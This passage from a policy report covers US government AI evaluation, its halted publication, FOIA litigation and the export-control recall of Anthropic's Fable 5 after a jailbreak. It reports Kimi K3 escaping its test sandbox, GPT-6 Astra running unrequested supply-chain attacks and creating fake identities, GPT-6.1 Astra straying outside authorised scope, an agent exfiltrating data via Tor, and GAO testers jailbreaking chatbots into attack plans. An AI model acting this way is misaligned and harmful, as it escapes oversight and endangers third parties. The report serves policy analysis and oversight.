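The real share may be lower. The figure appears in a passage about the centre's agreements with developers, and the centre doesn't need an agreement to test an open-weight model. If the figure excludes those tests, the only published evaluations it includes are the two joint reports of 2024, which make up less than 5% of the total. The centre also didn't say what counts as one evaluation. A model tested for both cyber and biological risks might count once or twice, and the September 2025 report, which covered three DeepSeek models, might count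 as one evaluation or several.

Since 2024, every main full report that CAISI has published on its own has been about a Chinese model. The reports include American models for comparison, and every model they cover had already been released when the report came out.

Part of the explanation is that the centre owes Moonshot and DeepSeek no confidentiality and received no secrets from them. The administration also wanted these reports. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions, and to publish the evaluations "as appropriate". The plan contained no matching instruction to publish results on American models. A buyer who relied on the centre's reports would have known a good deal about flaws in Chinese models but much less about flaws in the American models that most American companies use.

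### The halt of June 2026

White House officials had told CAISI to take down the 5 May announcement while they finished Executive Order 14409, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a 9 June Wall Street Journal article. The figure of more than 40 is still available because copies of the announcement survive on news-release sites.

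The Journal also reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had given the centre a broader instruction to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration put the order into effect. CAISI would continue testing and share its results inside the government. The newspaper cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work and said the whole administration was working closely together, but her quoted statement did not address the instruction.

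The Journal's sources disagreed about the reason for the halt. Part of it was fear of what models such as Mythos could do in a cyberattack. But some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over testing, and were upset that the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing. If those officials were right, the halt is weak evidence that publication had caused harm. The administration hasn't pointed to a published CAISI report that helped an attacker.

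CAISI was in a poor position to resist. In April the White House had removed its new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, also became CAISI's acting head. CAISI was short of money too, though it had more than its $10 million budget suggests. Transformer counted about $15 million for 2026, including half of a two-year government loan, and reported that UK AISI had almost six times as much funding and more than three times as many staff. Preparing a public version of a sensitive report takes time that a small staff may not have. But CAISI had published with similar resources before June, so a lack of money can't explain why it stopped then.

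In July, despite the halt, CAISI and UK AISI published their joint note on Kimi K3, which reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. CAISI's web page also includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, another exception to the halt. Both publications fit the earlier pattern, because they cover Chinese open-weight models. For Kimi K3, CAISI also had a British partner that could have published its own findings anyway.

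Even on Chinese models, the centre published less than before. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August. He cited reports that CAISI's latest evaluations no longer covered propaganda and censorship (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The administration's own plan had asked for these findings, and publishing them would do little to help hackers. Khanna asked Lutnick to provide, by 1 September, the specific justification for blocking the reports and removing the May announcement.

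Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, had already written to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. He supported a larger role for the NSA, but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". His main example was the work on DeepSeek, which had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. The press release *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) presented the request as a way to keep America competitive. Members of both parties therefore wanted CAISI to resume publishing, but they mostly cited its reports on Chinese models. Neither side explicitly asked for the results on unreleased American models, which make up much of what the centre has withheld.

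The Journal reported that the halt was to last while the administration implemented the order. The framework the order called for was complete by 1 August, but in November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about this.

### The framework and the lawsuit

The White House also kept the framework itself private, although at first it did not claim that the document was secret. Constantin (2026) reported on 3 August in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework, unlike the benchmarks, was not classified. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, a White House spokesperson later defended keeping it private by saying that officials don't have to broadcast something just because it is unclassified.

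Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes concentrated executive power, requested the document on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act lets anyone request federal records, which agencies may withhold only under one of nine exemptions. On 1 September the group sued two White House offices, the Treasury and the Commerce Department in the federal district court in Washington (Protect Democracy, *Complaint*, 2026). Its proposed order (Protect Democracy, 2026) would require the defendants to finish their searches by 15 September and hand over whatever was not exempt by the end of the month.

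Allen (2026) made the group's case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, arguing that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release their products and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. This may be exaggerated, since the executive order describes a voluntary process, but that is hard to prove without seeing the framework.

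The first records, totaling 132 pages, arrived by 15 September, but officials had blacked out nearly all of the substance. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. On the same day, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms on which companies join a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the identity of the "trusted partners", and the legal authority for all of it.

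On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information reported that this came despite an agreement between the two sides in September. The refusal included a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarised its contents:

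| Record | Length | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 pages | National security; cybersecurity information-sharing law; internal deliberation and legal advice |
| Draft executive order, 24 May 2026 | 7 pages | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 pages | National security; cybersecurity information-sharing law; confidential business information |

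The national-security exemption covers only properly classified information, which seems to conflict with the August reports that the framework was unclassified. Part of the document may be classified, or the reports may have been wrong. Officials may also have classified it after the request came in, which the rules allow if a senior official takes personal responsibility. Officials also claimed that they couldn't release any passage of the seven pages separately. A judge can read the document in private to check that claim, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 6 November.

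The index still shows that officials were, by 25 June, telling developers which partners could have early access to a covered model, five weeks before they finished the framework. So the process was evidently in use for at least one model before anyone had settled its written terms. In the index, the government cited the draft order of 24 May as its record of the legal authority for the framework and listed no document setting out the clearinghouse's terms.

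Even if Protect Democracy won everything it asked for, most of the testing would remain secret. The group asked for the rules and the identities of the participants, and its narrowed request does not include the benchmark, the threshold or any model's score.

### Tests with no public trace

Outsiders sometimes learn that a test took place but not what it found. Transformer reported that CAISI seemed to have tested Anthropic's models days before the government's export-control order took them offline in the summer of 2026, and that the evaluation had little influence on the decision. The public can't tell whether officials gave little weight to a reassuring result or an alarming one.

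The developers' system cards don't mention CAISI, and the reason is just as unclear. The centre may have found nothing that UK AISI had missed, it may have found something and kept it out of the cards, or the developers may have chosen not to mention the centre's work.

Other tests are never disclosed at all. A developer might shelve a model because of what CAISI found and never announce that the model existed. That would be the most valuable outcome a pre-deployment evaluation could have, but the public wouldn't know about it. A developer might also release a model despite a bad result that is never made public. We therefore can't tell from the published reports how often models fail, or even whether the reports overstate or understate the failure rate, because we don't know whether agencies are more inclined to withhold alarming results or dull ones.

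### An American agency that did publish

In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does not answer to the White House, published the kind of result that CAISI had been keeping private. The GAO had tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. Its investigators used the commercial products without telling the developers, so they needed no agreement with them.

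GAO investigators randomly assigned two of the products to a scenario involving a bomb and two to an attack on the power grid. All four initially refused some requests, but the investigators got around each one's safeguards in less than 12 hours. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the GAO checked the resulting plans with experts and judged them largely viable. The plans contained some errors, such as inaccurate maps and the wrong date for the target event.

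The GAO named the four products but did not reveal which one had produced which plan, and it withheld the prompts and the methods for getting past the safeguards. GAO official Kevin Walsh said this was for safety, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. The public still learned that all four products had given usable help, so it lost little by not knowing which plan came from which product. If only one had failed, the same precaution would have protected it and cast suspicion on the other three.

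### The reasons for withholding results

A published result could show attackers which model to use or how to get round its safeguards. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* explains that the GAO feared others would copy its experiments. But the GAO's report also shows that an agency can publish its conclusion and leave out the instructions. If the developer can fix the flaw, the agency can delay publication until it has been fixed, as researchers usually do with security holes in ordinary software.

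Delaying publication doesn't help when people have already downloaded an open-weight model. That may justify treating Kimi K3 differently, since a public warning was among the few things the two institutes could still do. But it isn't a reason to stay silent about an American model after its developer has fixed the problem.

Trade secrets are a better reason for delay than for permanent secrecy. A report on an unreleased model could reveal its existence, abilities and launch date, but most of that is public once the developer launches it. The two joint reports of 2024 avoided the problem by waiting until launch. In the lawsuit, the government claimed business confidentiality only for the 28 messages about trusted partners, not for the framework. It said the names in those messages came from developers' customer lists. Customer lists deserve protection, but an agency can remove the names from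 a test report without losing much.

The risk of losing access is harder to dismiss, because a company that expects embarrassing headlines can stop handing over its unreleased models. UK AISI's experience is some evidence against this fear, since it has published critical findings about named models from leading developers and still gets access to new ones. OpenAI also defended CAISI during the halt and wanted it to keep its powers, so at least one tested company did not treat the centre as a threat. But UK AISI promises to publish only a selection of its results. Developers may cooperate because they trust it to leave out the worst, and outsiders can't see what it leaves out. A rule requiring every result to be published might well drive some developers away.

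Keeping the criteria secret also gives developers more reason to fear that security officials will judge a model risky and slow its release. Analysts told the Journal that companies with this fear might change their release plans.

### The reasons for publishing them

The GAO report was specific enough for the developers to dispute, and its readers can weigh their objections. Anthropic objected that the tests captured a single moment, had too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between products, and the GAO agreed. Anthropic also questioned whether the chatbots had helped the investigators more than an ordinary internet search would have. The GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. OpenAI complained that the report did not always distinguish what ChatGPT had supplied from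 what the investigators had added.

An agency that showed its draft to the developer in private would catch some mistakes, but mainly those that make the model look worse than it is. The developer has little reason to point out that the testers used weak prompts and underestimated a dangerous ability. Independent researchers might point this out if they could read the method. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer for Protect Democracy, told Marcus that secrecy invites avoidable mistakes as well as corruption.

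Published results would also help buyers. *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026) supported the request for a quick court order. Rothrock is the chief executive of a company that makes AI litigation software for lawyers. A business like his has to choose which models to build on, and it can't test them with the safeguards removed, as a government does. Budd made the same argument about Chinese models, and it applies equally well to American ones.

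Buyers can misread a result, however. By the time the GAO published, the versions it had tested were months old, and all four developers said they had strengthened their safeguards since. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals, but nobody outside the company had verified this. A high score on a weapons test is also weak evidence of how well a model drafts contracts. Reports can reduce these problems by giving the version, the date and the number of trials, as the institutes' better ones have.

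The last argument is about fairness between companies. Constantin reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft of the framework. Semafor reported that leading developers had not seen the details before a White House briefing in August, and that companies outside the briefing might have to decide whether to join without reading the terms. On either account, a smaller company knew less than its largest competitors about a process that could affect its launch.

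The government could fix that without publishing anything, by sending the terms in confidence to every developer that asked. Companies would then have the same information when deciding whether to join, but they still couldn't tell whether officials apply the terms equally. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic gives developers a reason to want proof. To get it, they would need to see some of the results for their competitors' models, or trust somebody independent who had. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, made a broader complaint in the Associated Press report, which N+ carried in Spanish. He argued that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights into the background, and that officials should explain decisions with such large public consequences to the public.

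## What happened after models did badly

On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By about ten that night, no customer could use either model. Fable 5 had been open to the public for three days. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) described this as the first time the American government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

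Four other cases left enough of a public record to compare with it.

| Case | Who found the problem, and whom they told | Adverse result | Government demand and authority | What the developer did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | CAISI and UK AISI; told OpenAI | Weak safeguards | None; voluntary agreements | Fixed the flaws | One business day for CAISI's findings |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Amazon; told the White House | Jailbreak | Withdrawal, by telephone; then an export licence for foreign users | Withdrew both models, then added a filter | 18 days until the controls ended |
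| Kimi K3, July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI; told the public | Weak safeguards; later an escape from a private test | None known | No recall possible | No end point |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AISI; told the public after launch | Unrequested attacks in simulation | None known | Released the model and described such behaviour in its system card | UK AISI reported 25 days after launch |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's own testers | Straying outside authorised limits | None reported | Shelved the public release | Before launch |

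### What government testers had seen before the launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Everyone else got Fable 5, which *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. That claim depended on the safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor each exchange, and when they detect risky cyber or biological work, a weaker model called Opus 4.8 answers instead.

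Anthropic expected people to find some jailbreaks, and had warned at the launch that probably no model can resist all of them. It had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests, so that someone who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

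According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff had already spent thousands of hours in total trying to break these safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic didn't say how many of those hours were the government's, but its system card listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found.

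UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, although the difficulty of finding them varies a great deal. In one comparison of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government several times about the planned release of Fable 5, and that the government did not object. It isn't clear what an objection would have been based on, because the process under Executive Order 14409 did not yet exist. Trump had signed the order only a week before the launch, and the agencies had until August to set its threshold. Yet Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites multiple sources who said officials had told Anthropic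 that this release would be the order's first test case.

### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

The White House heard about the jailbreak from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to give them restricted information about cyberattacks. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

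Nobody has established whether Amazon was testing the model on its own initiative. Nolan notes that an unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. An Amazon spokesperson said that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

On Friday, officials pressed Anthropic to take the model down. David Sacks, the White House adviser, and unnamed officials gave the government's account of what followed. Anthropic's account comes from its own statements and from unnamed people close to the company.

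| Question | Government's account | Anthropic's account | What is confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did officials ask for? | They spent hours asking the company to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused | They telephoned at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline and no details; the company never refused a fix | The two sides spoke, and the model stayed up until the letter came |
| How serious was the jailbreak? | It opened the model's full cyber abilities | It was narrow and gave nothing that weaker models couldn't | An outside expert to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report agreed with the company |
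| Had a Chinese group used it? | Unnamed sources said officials suspected so | The White House never raised this with the company | Nothing |
| What was the decision based on? | The government's own evaluation of the risk | Verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak | No published evaluation |

Both accounts of the phone calls could be partly true. Officials may have spent hours asking Anthropic to act without telling it exactly what was wrong, while Dario Amodei, its chief executive, kept asking for evidence before he would withdraw a product. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) quotes Sacks's complaint that Anthropic "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to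 fix the flaw or pause access. On this account, both the jailbreak and the company's attitude contributed to the decision.

The evidence on how serious the findings were favours Anthropic, but the company produced most of it. When Anthropic reran the tasks in Amazon's report, three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same software vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research report. In an interview by Sy and Hudgins for PBS NewsHour, Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal said that other security experts who had seen the report held much the same view.

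Anthropic's description also changed. In its 12 June statement, it mentioned only that the technique had identified minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It added the exploit demonstration in its 30 June account. A comparison with weaker models covers only what Amazon had shown so far, but officials had to worry about what else the technique might unlock. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model underneath, a reliable way past the safeguards would have given the public something close to Mythos 5. That was a reasonable argument for a pause while testers found out how far the technique went, but a much weaker one for the order that followed.

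The claim about China is the least certain part of the story. Semafor's sources gave no evidence for the suspicion, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* still described the alleged link's role as unclear when the episode ended.

### An export order used as a recall

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., less than a day after Amazon's call. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off all users.

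An export control is a strange remedy for a jailbreak, because an American could use the jailbreak as easily as a foreigner. The order worked as a recall only because Anthropic couldn't tell its foreign users from its American ones. Security teams that Anthropic had chosen to receive Mythos 5, a model with fewer safeguards, also lost access to it.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence. Gizmodo reported that the letter did not mention cybersecurity. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied the restriction to all foreigners. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

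The essay's main doubt is whether a person who types a question into Fable 5 receives an export. Under American rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country only if the technology is "released" to them. Fable 5's users see its answers but not its parameters or source code. The Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service not covered by the rules.

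Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers (distillation). But the same rules exempt compiled software from this kind of control, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source code. The essay concludes that the order's legal basis was "novel and uncertain". On 23 June a company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order.

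In July, members of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, how it had reached the decision. S&P Global (2026) reported his answers. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had called the White House, but said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks. When they pressed him on whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said that was CAISI's job. He also said the State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the letter because no rule required them to.

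This is hard to reconcile with Transformer's report that CAISI's evaluation had little influence on the decision. CAISI could have evaluated the models before the launch, but it had less than a day to examine Amazon's findings, unless it had learned of them earlier. Readers could easily check Kessler's answer if the government published even a summary of the evaluation.

### The staged return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and the two sides met every day. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026) put the list at about 100 organisations and reported on 29 June that the Pentagon and the NSA had not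 yet approved the wider return. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland, reports that Anthropic had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. These conditions are too vague for an outsider to judge whether the company has met them. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a note by the law firm Spencer Fane, warns that the letter's terms need careful scrutiny even though the crisis is over.

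Anthropic's public commitments are more specific. It promised the government earlier access to major models and their safeguards, help from its engineers during tests, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. By then it had been working with officials for ten weeks, and it described some of these commitments as continuing what it already did.

The technical fix was a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, the fix made Fable 5 less useful without noticeably hindering attackers.

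CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that both versions are "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think that of the old version, its findings gave little support to the recall, but it has not confirmed this in a public report. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, even though the system is voluntary.

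Much of the harm fell on users. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers' automated work froze partway through and that companies rushed to replace Fable 5 with rivals, including cheaper Chinese models. British member of parliament Al Carns said hospitals and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes allied governments that had relied on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Some of the people the government wanted to protect from cyberattacks therefore lost a tool for preventing them.

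The recall also seems to have changed how OpenAI released its next model. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that at the government's request, the company would first offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration approved. Officials had begun sending developers the names of trusted partners by the day before, so they may have been handling both companies' lists at once. Axios reported that OpenAI considered the government's reviews unsustainable. No published test result explains why GPT-5.6 Sol needed this restriction.

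### Flaws that OpenAI fixed in a day

A year earlier, government testers at CAISI had found two security flaws in an OpenAI product without similar controversy. The product, ChatGPT Agent, launched in July 2025 and operates a web browser and other software on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent could have taken control of its session and posed as the user on websites where the user had logged in.

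That September, OpenAI said the attack had worked about half the time and that it had fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. UK AISI, which was testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse, sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI changed its software or retrained its classifiers in response to some of them.

OpenAI wanted the flaws fixed and could fix them on its own servers without withdrawing anything. The testers also went to OpenAI first and showed it the flaws. In the Fable case, Amazon's findings reached the White House before Anthropic had agreed that anything serious needed fixing.

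### A model that nobody could recall

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The next month, the model escaped its test environment during a third party's performance test and reached the open internet. In a letter to Lutnick published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, Representative Ro Khanna quotes the researcher who reported the escape as saying that Kimi K3 "doesn’t have the guardrails to prevent it from cheating or escaping the sandbox".

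An export-control letter could not help here, because the developer is Chinese and no longer controlled the copies of its model. Khanna asked Lutnick how the department planned to prevent similar incidents with future Chinese models. The remaining options were mostly defensive, such as warning users, repairing vulnerable systems, and asking companies to add filters to the versions they hosted.

The response looks backwards compared with the treatment of Fable 5. The American government shut down Fable 5, whose safeguards someone had to bypass, while a model whose safeguards failed without a bypass stayed in circulation. Capability may be part of the explanation. An administration official told Axios in June, before Kimi K3 came out, that no other model on the market had reached the level set by Mythos. But legal and technical reach clearly mattered too. The government could recall Fable 5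 because Anthropic was an American company that controlled every copy.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

UK AISI reported on 28 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, had attacked targets without permission. The institute tested a pre-release version in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, without being asked, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people depend on. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

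In contrast to the independent findings, OpenAI's own tests found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software-security company Socket, notes that OpenAI left the independent findings out of its launch announcement, although its system card described evaluations in which Astra attempted supply chain attacks and created fake identities.

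The results don't necessarily contradict each other, since a model can respect its limits in one setting and ignore them in another. But they show that a test's result depends heavily on who chooses the setting. A buyer who read only the announcement would have thought Astra much better behaved than its predecessor. UK AISI tested the model with the classifiers off, so its figure measures what the model tends to do when nothing blocks it. The rate among ordinary customers could be far lower.

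No recall or other government order is known to have followed. The model had been available since 3 September, and OpenAI was still using it in November to answer the GAO's findings. On 9 September, before UK AISI's report, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training and to add that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

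Some bad results call for changes by the tester as well as the developer. On 28 July, UK AISI's monitoring detected data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. UK AISI had given the agent open internet access and switched off the classifiers because it wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do. By October it had tightened the security of its evaluations and was publishing advice on safer technical practice.

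OpenAI handled Astra's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, differently. It shelved the public release planned for October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). No customer lost a tool, because none had started using the model. OpenAI made this decision itself, and nothing reported so far would stop it from releasing the model later. The case shows that a developer will sometimes hold back a model after a bad test, but it is not evidence that government testing caused OpenAI to do so.

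### The responses, and the parts that were missing

| Response | Where it happened | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | ChatGPT Agent; Fable 5's new classifier | The developer could change a model running on its own servers |
| Restricted access | Mythos 5 after 26 June; GPT-5.6 Sol | Officials and the developer could agree on a list of users |
| Delay | GPT-6.1 Astra | The public release had not happened |
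| Recall | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The developer controlled every copy |
| No known further restriction | Kimi K3; GPT-6 Astra after UK AISI's report | No agency had both the power to impose one and a rule requiring it |

No published threshold determined the response in any of these cases. The closest was the administration official's statement to Axios, after the shutdown, that anything at Mythos level or above would have to go through the government. That standard was defined by comparison with a product, and a developer can't measure its own model against it without knowing which abilities count.

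Anthropic says it had 90 minutes to withdraw its models, while the government had no deadline for examining a fix and deciding whether they could return. CAISI retested Fable 5's safeguards, and the retest may well have helped to end the controls, but neither the test nor its pass mark is public. Anthropic also had no obvious independent body to appeal to. It could negotiate with the officials who had issued the order, or go to court while its main product stayed offline.

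These five cases can't show how often each response occurs, because quiet fixes and ignored warnings may leave no public trace. The cases also differ in the model, the danger, the country and the politics, so it would be risky to attribute any outcome to a single cause. The Fable case came after months of conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Sacks denied that the dispute had influenced the decision, and there is no comparable shutdown of another company's model to check his claim against.

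### Whether voluntary testing is enough

ChatGPT Agent is the best example in favor of voluntary testing. Government experts found flaws that OpenAI had missed, and OpenAI fixed them faster than most regulators could have drafted an order, so forcing the company to cooperate would have added little.

But that case tested only whether a company would fix a flaw it acknowledged when the fix was easy. In June 2026 Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the flaw was serious, and officials wanted the company to withdraw a flagship product. Voluntary testing before the launch had not settled how to resolve such a disagreement. Both accounts of what followed reflect badly on the voluntary system. The government says cooperation failed and it had to use compulsion, while Anthropic describes officials abandoning the system within hours.

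The GPT-6 Astra case shows another weakness, which is that testing gave no one outside OpenAI a say in whether the model's behaviour was acceptable for release. The tests did find alarming behaviour, and attentive readers could learn about it from OpenAI's system card. Kimi K3 is even further from the voluntary model, because its developer had no known testing agreement with either institute.

The recall also makes evidence of voluntary cooperation harder to interpret. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June order. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime". When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol two weeks later, it may have acted out of caution, fear or both. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the threat might make laboratories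 less willing to tell the government about their models.

### Whether ad hoc recall is worse than a rule

The Fable case makes ad hoc recall look bad. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected to policy made through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, and Amodei had called for mandatory testing two days before the letter arrived. But the company complained that this decision did not follow a transparent process grounded in technical facts. Dozens of researchers and technology workers argued in an open letter that the government had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it.

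Improvisation has some advantages. Officials could act within a day on a danger that no benchmark had measured, and a company with a recalled model has a strong reason to find a fix quickly. Kessler said he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". A bad rule could also have done more damage than the letter did. If any successful jailbreak were grounds for recall, UK AISI's record suggests that every system it has tested would have to be recalled. Anthropic warned that this standard would halt new releases across the industry.

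So a workable rule has to say how bad a jailbreak must be. There was no agreed scale in June, as Anthropic acknowledged when it published a proposal for one. The proposal, which it began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how much ability it adds beyond what existing tools provide
- how many different harmful tasks it unlocks
- how little work an attacker needs to turn it into an attack
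- how easily other people could find it.

The scale would have made the argument in June easier to settle, but someone independent would have to do the scoring, because Anthropic has an interest in a scale that gives the jailbreak of its own model a low score. CAISI could repeat the company's comparison with weaker models to check how much ability the jailbreak added. Officials believed the technique opened Fable 5's full cyber abilities, while Anthropic believed it opened one narrow behaviour. Testers could have checked its breadth by trying it on a range of other tasks. Reports that five other companies had also found a workaround are relevant to how easy the technique was to discover, if they all found the same one.

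A fixed rule also doesn't need to be a single number, and the EU can order a recall without a numerical threshold. The American government could similarly have let its experts judge the danger while requiring written evidence, a named agency to run the retest, and an early expiry date for the order unless officials renewed it. A few days' pause would have given testers time to check whether Amazon's findings were as serious as officials feared, and if Anthropic was right, its customers would have had Fable 5 back much sooner.

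## Experiments on public and secret benchmarks

If a government delays or recalls models because of test scores, a score that is too high could keep a harmless model off the market, and one that is too low could let a dangerous model through. Researchers have measured errors in both directions, mostly on mathematics and programming benchmarks. Contamination raises scores, and preventing it is the main scientific reason for keeping tasks secret. Faulty tasks and faulty marking can move a score either way, and outsiders can't find those faults in a secret test.

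### How much contamination inflates scores

The simplest way to measure contamination is to write new questions that are as hard as the public ones, keep them private, and compare a model's scores on the two sets. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school-level word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The team worked at Scale AI, which later built DualChem, and called its new set GSM1k.

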